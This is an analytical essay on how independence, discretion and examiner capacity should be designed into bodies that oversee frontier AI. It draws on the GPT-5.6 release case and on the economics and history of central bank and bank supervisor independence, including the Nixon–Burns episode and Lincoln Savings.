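# Independence and discretion in technical bodies overseeing advanced AI

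## What do independence, discretion and examiner capacity mean for a body that oversees AI?

Since 2023 several governments have set up organisations to test the most capable AI systems, and a few have given such organisations power over the companies that build them. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the model to Britain and the United States, which both announced institutes in November 2023, and describes the early institutes as technical government bodies without regulatory powers. In the broad sense, an oversight body is any public or private organisation whose job is to test, examine or restrain developers of advanced AI. Anyone who designs one has to decide how far to shield it from politicians, how much to leave to its judgement, and how to staff it with people who can tell whether a company's account of its own product is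 true. The designers of central banks and bank supervisors faced the same questions decades ago.

In June 2026, OpenAI had a model, GPT-5.6, ready for possible general release the following week. Two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science policy, asked the company to start with a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small unit in the Commerce Department, ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July.

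It is hard to say who decided this. A source told reporters that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that timing was up to the companies. The president's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, supports the official on the law, since it provides only for voluntary testing and explicitly states that it should not be read as a licensing scheme. But OpenAI said in a statement in Fortune (2026) that it limited the preview at the government's request. CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026) found that AI companies were confused about which agency was in charge.

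The basis for the decision is also unclear. The testing framework that the June order called for did not yet exist. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials finished it in August but had not published it by 10 September. In November, they declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The testers' findings are not public either, so outsiders cannot tell whether the testers found nothing or found something that officials weighed and accepted.

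Independence concerns who makes a decision, discretion concerns the basis for it, and examiner capacity concerns whose knowledge it rests on. Independence is the degree to which a body can decide, spend, hire and publish without approval or reprisal from politicians. Discretion is the authority to decide a case by judgement where no rule dictates the outcome. Examiners are staff who inspect a firm from the inside and judge its condition. Examiner capacity is their number, skill, experience, access and tools, relative to the firms they examine.

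The main bodies to which these terms apply are:

- The US centre, which tests models under voluntary agreements and sits in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its new name heads its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*; "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.
- The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the British government.
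- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, which since 2 August 2026 has been able to demand information, obtain access to models, require fixes and impose fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) sets out.
- State offices in the US, chiefly in New York and California, whose legislatures have passed laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury.
- Private evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, which test models by agreement with the companies that make them.

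### Independence to do what?

*How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) distinguishes two kinds of independence. A central bank has goal independence when it may choose its final goals, for instance by deciding that steady output matters more than steady prices. It has instrument independence when somebody else sets the goals and the bank chooses how to pursue them. The paper's example of instrument independence without goal independence was the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, whose contract with the government fixed its goals precisely and left the methods to the bank. A central bank ordered to increase the money stock at a given rate would have neither kind of independence.

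Debelle and Fischer favoured giving a central bank instrument independence but not goal independence. Steadier inflation can mean less steady output, and they did not think the bank should make the choice between the two. A clearly specified goal would also let others hold the bank to account for missing it.

An AI overseer would have goal independence if it could decide for itself whether to address biological weapons, job losses or both, and how much risk to accept for how much benefit. It would have instrument independence if a legislature told it to keep models from giving serious help to someone building a biological weapon, and let it choose the tests. The two are harder to separate here than in monetary policy, where an inflation target is a number. Whoever picks the pass mark for the test also decides how much help counts as "serious", which is a good part of the goal.

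Unranked goals also make the limits of a body's discretion less clear. NIST has the US centre focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons, but also wants it to serve as industry's main contact in government and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation. When these goals conflict, someone other than the centre may have to choose between them.

### The four dimensions of supervisory independence

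In *Should Financial Sector Regulators Be Independent?*, a pamphlet from the International Monetary Fund, Quintyn and Taylor (2004) set out what bank supervisors need for their decisions to be really their own. Like Debelle and Fischer, they leave the goals to politicians and the means to the agency. They distinguish regulatory, supervisory, institutional and budgetary independence.

Regulatory independence is wide freedom to write the technical rules, such as, in banking, minimum capital and limits on exposure to any one borrower. Quintyn and Taylor argued that people who write their own rules are more motivated to enforce them and can change them without a long political fight. For AI, an obvious example is the threshold above which a model counts as dangerous enough to need testing. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency, not the Commerce Department's testers,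 sets that threshold, using a classified benchmark and after consulting White House officials and others.

Supervisory independence concerns individual cases, such as inspecting a firm, penalising it or taking away its licence. Quintyn and Taylor considered it difficult to guarantee because much of the work happens out of public view and interference can be subtle. They wanted supervisors to have protection from personal lawsuits, enough pay to keep competent people and discourage bribery, and sole authority over licences. An AI examiner has this independence if she can report that a new model's safeguards are too weak and the finding stands even when a minister wants the launch to go ahead. In the GPT-5.6 case, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, discussed the model directly with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. There may have been nothing wrong with that conversation, but politicians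 can use such direct contact to settle a case without the examiners.

An institutionally independent body stands outside the executive and the legislature. Its senior staff have secure tenure, with clear rules on dismissal that ideally involve two government bodies. A commission of several experts leads it, and its decisions are as open as commercial secrecy allows. Tenure was not secure at the US centre for AI safety, where a director appointed in April 2026 lost the job within days, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

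Budgetary independence means that nobody can use an agency's funding to pressure it. An AI testing unit lacks it if a government that dislikes a result can cut next year's money for computing time. Quintyn and Taylor wanted publicly funded agencies to propose their own budgets, using objective criteria, and to make their own staffing decisions. Industry fees are the usual alternative, but they make the agency more dependent on the firms it oversees. They may also dry up in a crisis, when the agency needs them, so Quintyn and Taylor advised building up a reserve. Both problems would probably be worse in AI, because a levy on frontier developers (the companies building models at or near the current limit of capability) would fall on only a handful of firms.

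### On paper, in practice, and from whom

A body can lack all four in practice even when a statute grants them. Its actual independence, as opposed to the independence set out in law, is how politicians treat it. Debelle and Fischer warned that most measures of central bank independence rest on legal provisions, which "do not necessarily translate into effective action". Economists therefore also look at behaviour, such as how often a central bank's governor changes.

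The Associated Press describes the US centre, for example, as an independent division of the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be altered or muted, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. An informal request like this need not change the organisation chart, so a researcher who coded the centre's independence from its founding documents would miss it.

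Independence from industry is separate from independence from politicians. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that agencies tend to respond to the best-organised interest groups. Quintyn and Taylor drew on his argument and concluded that a regulator free of politicians runs a greater risk of capture, which means serving the interests of the firms it oversees. For banks they still put political independence first, because many governments had stakes in the banking system and a dismal record of meddling in it.

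Much AI testing depends on the companies' consent. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced such arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. A body that relies on voluntary access could be fully independent of politicians and still have to keep the developers content.

### Rules and judgement

In banking, regulation means writing and enforcing general rules, while supervision means continually examining particular firms, with the power to demand changes. In *Evolving Bank Supervision*, Michael Hsu (2024) compared regulation to speed limits and supervision to safe driving. Hsu was then acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks. A supervisor's job is to notice when a bank follows every rule but is still badly run.

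Speed laws show the difference between rules and discretion. If the limit is 50 kilometres an hour, a police officer only needs a speed gun to tell that a driver at 60 has broken it. If the law instead asks drivers to go no faster than is safe in the conditions, the officer has to judge the rain, the traffic and the tyres. An AI rule might require 30 days of testing for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A discretionary regime would let examiners hold back a model until they were satisfied with its safeguards. The GPT-5.6 preview was extremely discretionary. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that officials approved around 20 companies for access, and Altman told his staff that they were doing so "customer by customer".

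Regulation tends to rely on rules, and supervision on discretion. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as strong powers to gather information combined with discretion to act on it, through measures ranging from informal advice to delaying a launch. But supervisors can also follow a checklist, and Hsu observed that they are inclined to do so after public criticism. Quintyn and Taylor recommended binding supervisors to preset sanctions, arguing that politicians and bankers would then have fewer decisions to try to influence.

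Independence matters mainly where someone has to exercise judgement. Debelle and Fischer noted that if a rule fixes monetary policy completely, a country doesn't need an independent central bank, "just a technical institute to implement the rule". Similarly, if an AI threshold needed no interpretation, shielding the people who apply it would matter less, and the political fight would move to whoever writes it.

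### The ability to examine

A body that relies on judgement needs staff capable of it. Hsu called supervision a craft, and the OCC's figures show that its staff take years to learn it. An examiner may need more than five years of training and tests to be commissioned, and the examiners in charge of large banks average 29 years at the agency. No AI overseer can have staff with decades of experience of frontier models, because neither the models nor the overseers have existed that long.

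Staffing, budget and access to models matter as much as examiners' skill. The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of any body on the list above, but its planned staff and budget were inadequate for enforcement, according to a report by the organisation Pour Demain cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Even skilled testers can't examine a model they don't have. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

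Independence, discretion and capacity therefore vary separately, as a few simplified types show.

| Type of body | Independence from politicians | Discretion | Examiner capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical institute that applies a fixed threshold | High | Low | Enough to run the set test |
| Testing unit whose cases the president's staff decide | Low | High, but in politicians' hands | Varies |
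| Commission with secure tenure and funds, but no access to models | High | High on paper | Close to none |
| Skilled research institute inside a ministry | Low in law, perhaps higher in practice | Over what to study, not over releases | High while developers cooperate |

### Why compare AI with banking?

Firms in many fields know more about their risks than the government does. Besides banking, Wills lists aviation, nuclear power, food and drugs, and environmental protection as fields where supervision has become established for that reason. Banking, though, shares a particular combination of features with frontier AI. A few very large firms dominate it. Hsu counted 32 American banks with more than $100 billion in assets each, and over $17 trillion between them. Outsiders cannot easily judge a bank's condition, so supervisors go in and look. Similarly, an AI developer may know of new capabilities,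 or use them internally, well before the public hears of them. Banking also changes quickly. Hsu warned that controls that worked a couple of years ago may not work now because hackers and fraudsters keep improving.

Mistakes in oversight can also harm people outside the company being overseen. When politicians press supervisors to keep a failing bank open, the eventual cost tends to grow, and taxpayers pay much of it. If a developer releases a model that makes hacking easy, many of the victims will be people who never used the model.

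Banking also offers evidence that most other fields lack. Countries have given central banks and bank supervisors independence at different times and to different degrees, and economists have measured what followed. The comparison with AI is far from perfect, because bank examiners use ratios that their whole profession understands, while nobody has an agreed measure of how safe a model is. The evidence also covers both setting interest rates and supervising banks, which are different jobs. As Quintyn and Taylor pointed out, a central bank that sets interest rates does not coerce anyone in particular. A supervisor who revokes a licence, however, uses the power of the state against a private firm. An AI overseer that can block a release has a job much closer to the supervisor's, so the record of bank supervision should count for more than the better-known record on inflation.

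## Why were central banks given independence, and did it work?

Economists based the case for central bank independence on inflation, and most of their tests of it also concern inflation. When a central bank cuts short-term interest rates, households and firms borrow and spend more, and unemployment tends to fall for a while. Prices usually start rising faster a year or more later. A politician facing an election therefore has a reason to want a cut.

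Very few countries had a meaningfully independent central bank in 1985 (Rogoff, 2021, *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*). Inflation had passed 20% in Britain and Japan in the 1970s, and as late as 1992 it was above 40% in 45 countries. Some form of independence is now the norm in rich countries and common in poorer ones.

Central banks were given independence partly because politicians can be short-sighted, but the theory that economists found persuasive implies that even a well-meaning and well-informed government would produce too much inflation.

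### Promises that a government has reason to break

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of houses on a flood plain. Suppose a government prefers that nobody build there, and announces that it will never pay for dams or levees. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once enough houses stand on the plain, the government will want to protect them. So they build, and the army's engineers then put up the levees.

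Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The policy that is best to announce is no longer best to carry out once other people have relied on it. Patents raise the same problem. Before an invention exists, a government wants to promise the inventor a monopoly. Once it exists, the public would gain if the government cancelled the patent and let anyone copy the product. Hardly anyone recommends this, because future inventors would expect their patents to be cancelled too.

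The government in these examples understands the future perfectly well and wants what its citizens want. Kydland and Prescott said explicitly that their case against discretion did not assume policymakers were "stupid or evil". They argued that when a policymaker picks the best available action at each date, people can predict the choice and act on that prediction before it is made.

Kydland and Prescott's remedy was a rule, preferably one simple enough that the public could see when a policymaker departed from it. They suggested that Congress might legislate monetary rules that took effect only after a two-year delay, which would make improvising nearly impossible. They did not propose an independent central bank. "Rules Rather than Discretion" (1977) was one of two articles that won them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

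### The model in numbers

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the argument into a formula. In each period the policymaker wants to make this loss as small as possible:

L = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages and prices. The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster the higher inflation goes. The second term is the benefit of surprising people. If prices rise more than workers and firms had allowed for, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and employers hire more. The government also gains because its debt loses real value. The United States had about $1 trillion of public debt in 1981, and Barro and Gordon calculated that each extra percentage point of unexpected inflation cut its real value by about $10 billion. The weight a measures how much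 society dislikes inflation, and b measures how much it values a surprise.

If a = 1 and b = 4, with inflation in per cent, the marginal cost of inflation is aπ and the marginal benefit is b. The policymaker therefore raises inflation until the two are equal, at π = b/a = 4. People can work this out, so they expect 4%. Inflation then matches expectations, so the second term is zero and the loss is ½ × 4² = 8.

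Suppose the government promises zero inflation, people believe it, and it keeps its word. Both terms are zero, so the loss is 0, which everyone prefers to 8. But once people expect zero, the government can do better still by producing 4% inflation. The inflation adds 8 to the loss and the surprise subtracts 4 × 4 = 16, so the loss is −8, which is a gain. Anyone who understands this will not believe the promise, so the economy ends up with 4% inflation, no extra jobs and a loss of 8.

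Barro and Gordon found that concern for its reputation only partly helps a government keep its promises on inflation. In their model, after a government breaks its promise, people expect the discretionary 4% inflation in the next period and then trust the government again. The government therefore gains 8 now by cheating and loses 8 next period. If it cares even slightly less about next period than about this one, it will still break a promise of zero inflation.

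A government can, however, credibly promise inflation slightly above zero, because it would gain less from breaking that promise than from breaking a promise of zero. If it counts next period's losses at 90% of their value, the lowest rate it can credibly promise is about 0.2%. If it counts them at half, for example because it expects to leave office soon, the lowest rate is about 1.3%. The problem therefore exists even when politicians have long horizons, but short horizons make it worse.

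### Appointing someone who dislikes inflation more

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, suggested giving the decision to somebody whose tastes differ from society's. Suppose the government appoints a central banker with a = 4 and leaves her alone. She chooses inflation of π = 4/4 = 1%. People know her tastes and expect 1%, so there is no surprise. Society still judges the result by its own a = 1, which gives a loss of ½ × 1² = 0.5. This is far lower than 8, and nobody has had to make a promise they would later want to break.

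On this arithmetic the ideal central banker would care only about inflation, but economies suffer shocks, which are the reason not to appoint such a person. Barro and Gordon let b vary because an event like a supply shock or a war can make surprise inflation more valuable. Suppose that b is 2 in half of all years and 6 in the other half, and that the central banker learns which kind of year it is only after people have formed their expectations. The results for four arrangements are below, with negative losses again meaning gains.

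| Who sets policy | Inflation when b = 2 | Inflation when b = 6 | Average loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government, at its own discretion (a = 1) | 2% | 6% | 6 |
| Nobody: a fixed rule of zero inflation | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| A banker with a = 4 | 0.5% | 1.5% | −0.375 |
| A banker with a = 1 and a performance contract | −2% | 2% | −2 |

The a = 4 banker now beats the fixed rule, because she lets inflation rise in the years when it does the most good. But she varies it by only one point between the two kinds of year, while society would prefer four. A stricter banker would respond even less. In this example the best appointee has a = 5, and anyone stricter does worse. Rogoff proved that, in general, the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation, and that under her employment swings too much when supply shocks are large.

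Rogoff had trouble publishing the paper. He later recalled referees objecting that a government could end a central bank's independence whenever it liked, and that a government unable to commit itself to low inflation should be no more able to commit itself to leaving the central bank alone. He answered that institutions slow governments down. A government that controls interest rates can cut them in an afternoon, while repealing a central bank's statute takes a vote and a public argument. This answer is plausible, but it makes the value of independence depend on how hard it is for politicians to interfere, which varies a great deal between countries.

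### A contract instead of a personality

A government could also keep a banker who shares society's tastes and change what she is rewarded for. Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, showed that a penalty tied to actual inflation can remove the bias without weakening the response to shocks. In the example, the banker pays a penalty of 4 for each point of inflation. She then chooses π = b − 4, which averages zero and still moves by the full four points. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* derives the same result with an explicit inflation target set below the rate society wants.

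New Zealand came closest to putting this into practice. Under its 1989 Reserve Bank Act, the governor and the finance minister jointly set an inflation target, initially 0–2%, which they could revise only in writing and in public (Walsh, 1995, *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*). The agreement listed events that excused a miss, such as a natural disaster or a jump in import prices. If the bank missed the target without one of these excuses, the government could dismiss the governor.

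Walsh himself described the limits of contracts. A penalty on inflation alone works only if the banker already weighs unemployment as society does. A government that wants a pre-election boom may also privately welcome a breach of the contract and decline to enforce it. Walsh hoped that requiring any change to be public would deter this. He also argued against letting central bankers write their own objectives, because in his model a banker who could do so would ignore unemployment entirely, however much society cared about it. The theory thus supports Debelle and Fischer's recommendation that politicians choose the goal and the bank choose the means.

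### Comparing countries

To test these claims, economists had to score central bank laws numerically. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti built an index of legal independence for 72 countries over four decades. A central bank scores higher if, for example, its governor has a long term and protection from dismissal, or if the law restricts its lending to the government.

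*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) is the best-known study. It compared sixteen rich countries, using average inflation from 1955 to 1988, and found that those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation. It found little sign that independence affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates. These results roughly match the Barro–Gordon model, which predicts that political control raises inflation without bringing any economic benefit.

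Sixteen countries is a small sample. Debelle and Fischer noted that when Cukierman added developing countries, the relationship between legal independence and inflation lost its statistical significance and even changed sign.

Later datasets are much bigger. Ana Carolina Garriga coded the laws of 182 countries from 1970 to 2012, and Davide Romelli tracked reforms year by year, which lets researchers compare a country with its own past. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) uses Romelli's index to date 89 reforms between 1968 and 2023, counting only each country's first large increase in independence. It compares these countries with ones that had not yet reformed, and adjusts for the reformers' higher starting inflation (12.8% against 8.8%).

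The variability of inflation did not change in the first five years. In years five to nine, the standard deviation of inflation, a measure of how much it fluctuates, was about a quarter lower. This result held in seven versions of the method. It concerns variability, not the average level of inflation, although just under a third of the improvement came from inflation being lower.

### Did the laws cause the low inflation?

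Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that legal independence for central banks did not itself cause low inflation. Banks and other lenders lose money when inflation erodes the value of the debts people owe them. Where the financial industry is politically strong, it lobbies for low inflation and for an independent central bank to deliver it. When Posen controlled for a measure of the industry's opposition to inflation, legal independence no longer helped to explain which countries had low inflation. On his view, a country that copied Germany's central bank law without similar political support for stable prices should not expect the law to lower inflation. Debelle and Fischer raised a similar concern about the general public, since a nation that hates inflation may both vote for low inflation and set up an independent central bank.

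In 1997, Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron added other plausible causes of inflation to the comparison, such as openness to trade and the government's need for revenue. They found that these mattered a good deal and that central bank independence hardly mattered. *Central bank independence and inflation performance* likewise finds that the structure of the labour market and the exchange-rate regime help explain inflation.

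Exchange rates complicate the evidence, because a country that fixes its currency to the dollar has to follow American interest rates fairly closely, however independent its central bank is by law. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* criticised the early studies for mixing years of fixed and floating exchange rates. It also suggested that they might have found only the immediate cause of low inflation, without explaining why some countries choose to have an independent central bank.

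A lasting national dislike of inflation, or a banking lobby that has always been strong, cannot explain why a country's inflation became steadier after a reform. If a gradual change in public opinion had caused both, inflation would probably have started to become steadier before the reform, and it didn't. But during the five-year delay after the reform, the government might also have cut its deficit, opened up to trade or changed its exchange-rate policy, and those changes could explain some of the improvement.

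*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) offers an explanation for why similar laws have such different effects. A new statute adds little where courts, legislatures and elections already constrain politicians, because policy there is usually tolerable before the reform. Politicians who face almost no constraint can ignore the statute. Reform should therefore make the most difference in countries between these extremes, and Acemoglu and colleagues found this pattern for central banks.

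The former socialist countries illustrate the problem of weak institutions. In the 1990s they gave their new central banks more legal independence, on average, than rich countries' banks had in the 1980s. Cukierman, Miller and Neyapti studied 26 of these countries in *Central Bank Reform, Liberalization and Inflation in Transition Economies* and found legal independence unrelated to inflation in the early stages of liberalisation.

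### Watching what politicians do

If governors leave whenever a new finance minister arrives, their legal protection from dismissal is not working. Cukierman and colleagues therefore supplemented their index of legal independence with the turnover rate of governors and a questionnaire that specialists answered for 23 countries. Debelle and Fischer report that frequent turnover is associated with higher inflation and slower growth in samples that include developing countries. The legal index is much less informative about these countries, where law and practice tend to differ more.

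Turnover among governors can also be a misleading measure of independence. A government may sack its governor because inflation is already high, in which case the inflation caused the turnover. And a governor who does whatever the president wants may stay in office for years.

Researchers have therefore tried to measure political pressure directly. Carola Binder searched news archives for evidence of it on 118 central banks and compiled a monthly record. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026) reports that she found pressure for easier money was associated with higher inflation afterwards. Her record covers many countries but misses pressure that was never made public. Better records exist for the United States.

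### Nixon and Burns

Richard Nixon blamed tight money for his defeat in the 1960 presidential election. As president, he wanted to avoid a repeat in 1972. He appointed Arthur Burns, a friend and White House adviser, to chair the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank. At the swearing-in in January 1970, Nixon joked that he respected Burns's independence but hoped he would independently conclude that the president's views were the right ones.

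In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) counted more than 800 personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials in the presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016. Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had 6. The average was about 3 per quarter, but Nixon and Fed chair Arthur Burns had 17 in each of the last two quarters of 1971.

A president might call the Fed chair in a recession just to ask what is going on, so contact alone does not show pressure. For 1971, though, there is other evidence. On Christmas Eve, Nixon's secret taping system recorded him asking his adviser George Shultz whether they had pushed Burns about as far as they could on the money supply. In his diary, which became public in 2008, Burns described a "stern letter" from the president urging him to expand the money supply.

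Burns's colleagues seem to have thought policy was too loose before the 1972 election. Between his appointment and the election, members of the Fed's rate-setting committee cast 22 dissenting votes, 20 of them for tighter policy. From the election until Nixon resigned, they cast 17, of which 12 were for easier policy.

This does not quite prove that Burns gave in. He never admitted it in the diary, and Fed historian Robert Hetzel argues that Burns sincerely believed inflation came from causes such as union power, which interest rates could do little about. Drechsel considers the evidence of influence stronger, partly because policy in late 1971 was much looser than economic conditions could explain.

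Drechsel then used a statistical model of how contacts, interest rates, prices, output and public finances move together over time. To separate political pressure from everything else that affects these variables, he defined a pressure shock as an event that raises contacts, lowers interest rates and raises prices, and he required it to be the main cause of the jump in contacts in late 1971. This definition assumes that prices rise during the first two quarters, so only the later change in prices and the effect on output are findings.

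A shock of 10 extra contacts in a quarter lowered interest rates by about one percentage point and left prices about 4% higher after several years. Applying half as much pressure as Nixon for six months would mean 17 contacts, so Drechsel multiplied the estimate by 1.7 to get a price rise of about 7%. He found little sign that output rose, and unemployment did not fall. After an ordinary interest-rate cut of the same size, in data ending in 1987, output rose by about 2% after two years, and the rise in prices was short-lived.

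Drechsel argues that the same rate cut works so much worse when a president has asked for it because people notice the pressure. Professional forecasters' expectations of inflation rose by about four percentage points in the five to six years after a pressure shock, compared with about one point after an ordinary cut. Pressure that newspapers reported also had a larger effect on prices. This fits the theory well in one respect, since expected inflation brings no benefits. But expectations began to rise only after about three years, which makes it harder to explain why output did not rise before then.

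The 7% is very uncertain, with a wide range of plausible estimates. An earlier version of the paper, Drechsel's *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, put it at more than 8%. The effect is weaker without the years before 1951, when the Fed was formally less independent. But adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s as a second episode gave similar results, so the finding does not depend on Nixon alone.

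Drechsel also checked whether his result reflected other events of 1971, such as the end of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates. A general inflation shock from that year raised prices only briefly. Even so, American prices doubled between 1971 and 1981, so a 7% rise would account for only a small part of the increase.

Burns ran the Fed for eight years, so a researcher who measured independence by how often chairs left would have rated the Fed of the 1970s as quite independent. So would one who relied on its statute. Checking for legal protection against dismissal, the issue in *Trump v. Cook*, would not have revealed Nixon's influence either, because he got his way without dismissing anyone.

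The number of private meetings can also be a poor measure of political pressure. The Fed chair's calendars show only 9 meetings with Donald Trump in his first term, yet Rogoff described Trump and his advisers as routinely attacking the Fed in public for keeping interest rates too high.

### How strong is the case for monetary policy?

Rogoff thinks independence did more than anything else to end the high inflation of the 1970s and 1980s. He acknowledges that cheap Chinese imports and computers helped, but argues that the timing of each country's success suggests its central bank mattered most. The objections from Posen, Campillo and Miron make so strong a claim hard to accept. Many countries changed much else at about the same time as they reformed their central banks.

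Achieving low inflation may also have reduced output more than the early studies suggested. If people trust an independent bank to bring inflation down, they should adjust their wages and prices quickly, and the recession should be mild. Debelle and Fischer compared the Fed with Germany's Bundesbank, then the leading example of an independent central bank. In the early 1980s, the United States lost output worth about 1.8% of GDP for each percentage point that inflation fell, while Germany lost about 3.6%. Across the industrial countries, recessions reduced output more where the central bank was more independent. Debelle and Fischer concluded that a central bank can be too independent, as Rogoff's model also implies.

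The best-supported claim is that politicians who push a central bank towards easier money get more inflation and no lasting growth. Alesina and Summers came close to this finding by comparing countries, and Drechsel reached it by studying eighty years of one country's history. The effect of a new statute granting independence is much less certain. By itself, it seems to help after about five years in countries where the law partly constrains politicians, and it may do very little elsewhere.

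None of this shows whether independence improves bank supervision, where no monthly index reveals that a decision was wrong.

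## Does political independence also help bank supervisors?

Politicians have much the same reason to interfere with bank supervisors as with central banks. Closing a failing bank is immediately unpopular, while the cost of leaving it open comes later and may fall on another government. Bank supervision also has a time inconsistency problem. A government may require banks to write off a minimum share of their bad loans each year, but bankers have a reason to delay if they expect ministers to relax the rule before an election, when easy credit wins votes.

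The evidence on inflation isn't enough to answer this question, though, because a supervisor uses the state's power against particular firms, largely out of public view. If a bank survives, outsiders can't easily tell whether its supervisor was skilful or the bank was never in danger. Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth (2020), in *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?*, argue that the lack of a measurable target makes independent supervisors harder to hold to account. The people who lose from a decision, such as a family refused a mortgage because of a limit on large loans, are also easier to identify.

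An independent central bank does not guarantee an independent supervisor. In about a third of countries, the central bank does not supervise banks, according to *Regulatory independence and financial stability* (Sowerbutts, 2025). Fraccaroli and colleagues cite work by Aklin and Kern showing that financial regulation tended to weaken after governments made their central banks independent. Looser regulation lets a government expand credit before an election even when it no longer controls interest rates. Monetary independence may therefore have made supervision worse in some countries.

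### Lincoln Savings

Lincoln Savings and Loan was a California thrift, a kind of bank that traditionally takes savings deposits and lends to home buyers. A property company run by Charles Keating bought it in February 1984 for $51 million. Lincoln had about $1 billion in assets, funded by federally insured deposits, as Judge Sporkin noted in *Lincoln Savings & Loan Ass'n v. Wall* (1990). Keating put a much larger share of that money into property, so taxpayers stood to lose far more than he did if the investments failed.

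The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which supervised thrifts, had limited risky investments of this kind. Its examiners in San Francisco began reviewing Lincoln in March 1986 and found that it had exceeded the limit by more than $600 million. William Black, a regulator who worked on the case, calls this the largest violation in the agency's history. Black (2012), in *We Were Regulators Once*, says managers forged scores of documents to hide it. He is not a neutral witness, because Keating tried to get him fired.

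According to Black, Keating first sought help inside the agency by persuading the Reagan administration to appoint his tax lawyer, Lee Henkel, to the three-member Board. Henkel proposed a rule change that would have excused Lincoln's violation, and resigned after Black exposed him. Keating had also spent $1.3 million on five senators, according to The Nation's *S&Ls, Big Banks and Other Triumphs of Capitalism*.

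On 2 April 1987 four of the senators, Alan Cranston, Dennis DeConcini, John Glenn and John McCain, met the Board's chairman, Edwin Gray, with no staff present. Deseret News' *Ex-regulator calls meeting intimidating* (1990) reports Gray's later testimony that DeConcini had offered him a deal in which the Board would drop the investment rule and Lincoln would make more home loans. The senators denied this. Gray turned them down and suggested that they talk to the regulators in San Francisco, which they did a week later, joined by Donald Riegle. Black took notes at that meeting, which he says the senators accepted as accurate, and he reports that they proposed the deal again. The regulators told them about the forgeries.

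In May 1987 the San Francisco office recommended seizing Lincoln, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seidman Says Wall Erred by Meeting With Lincoln Chief*. Gray's term ended in June. In January 1988, Cranston arranged for Keating to meet Gray's successor, Danny Wall, who then told his staff to find "an amicable resolution", in Black's account. Officials in Washington threw out the examiners' report and took Lincoln away from the San Francisco office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big-Name Staff at Issue in Lincoln S&L Furor*. In June 1988 the Board signed an agreement with Lincoln that provided for a new examination.

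Lincoln's deposits grew from $1.7 billion at the end of 1984 to $4.1 billion in September 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gonzalez Rips Regulators Over Lincoln S&L*. The government took control on 14 April 1989, 23 months after the San Francisco office had recommended it. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Events in the Keating Five Case* (1991) puts the eventual cost to taxpayers at $2.6 billion. Keating's company sued to get Lincoln back, but Sporkin ruled that the Board had been "fully justified" in seizing it.

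It is hard to say how much of the delay the senators caused. In a memo obtained by the Los Angeles Times (*Federal S&L Regulators Leaked Secret Lincoln Data, Memo Says*), the Board gave other reasons for its leniency. The Board said that Lincoln did not appear to be insolvent, that competent people disagreed about its risks, and that its relations with the San Francisco office had broken down. Roger Martin, a Board member, said he had never encountered political interference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hiring of Ex-Government Officials Cited*. The Senate's ethics committee was hardest on Cranston, whom it later reprimanded. It said that DeConcini and Riegle had appeared to act improperly and that Glenn and McCain had shown poor judgement, the Roanoke Times (1991) reported.

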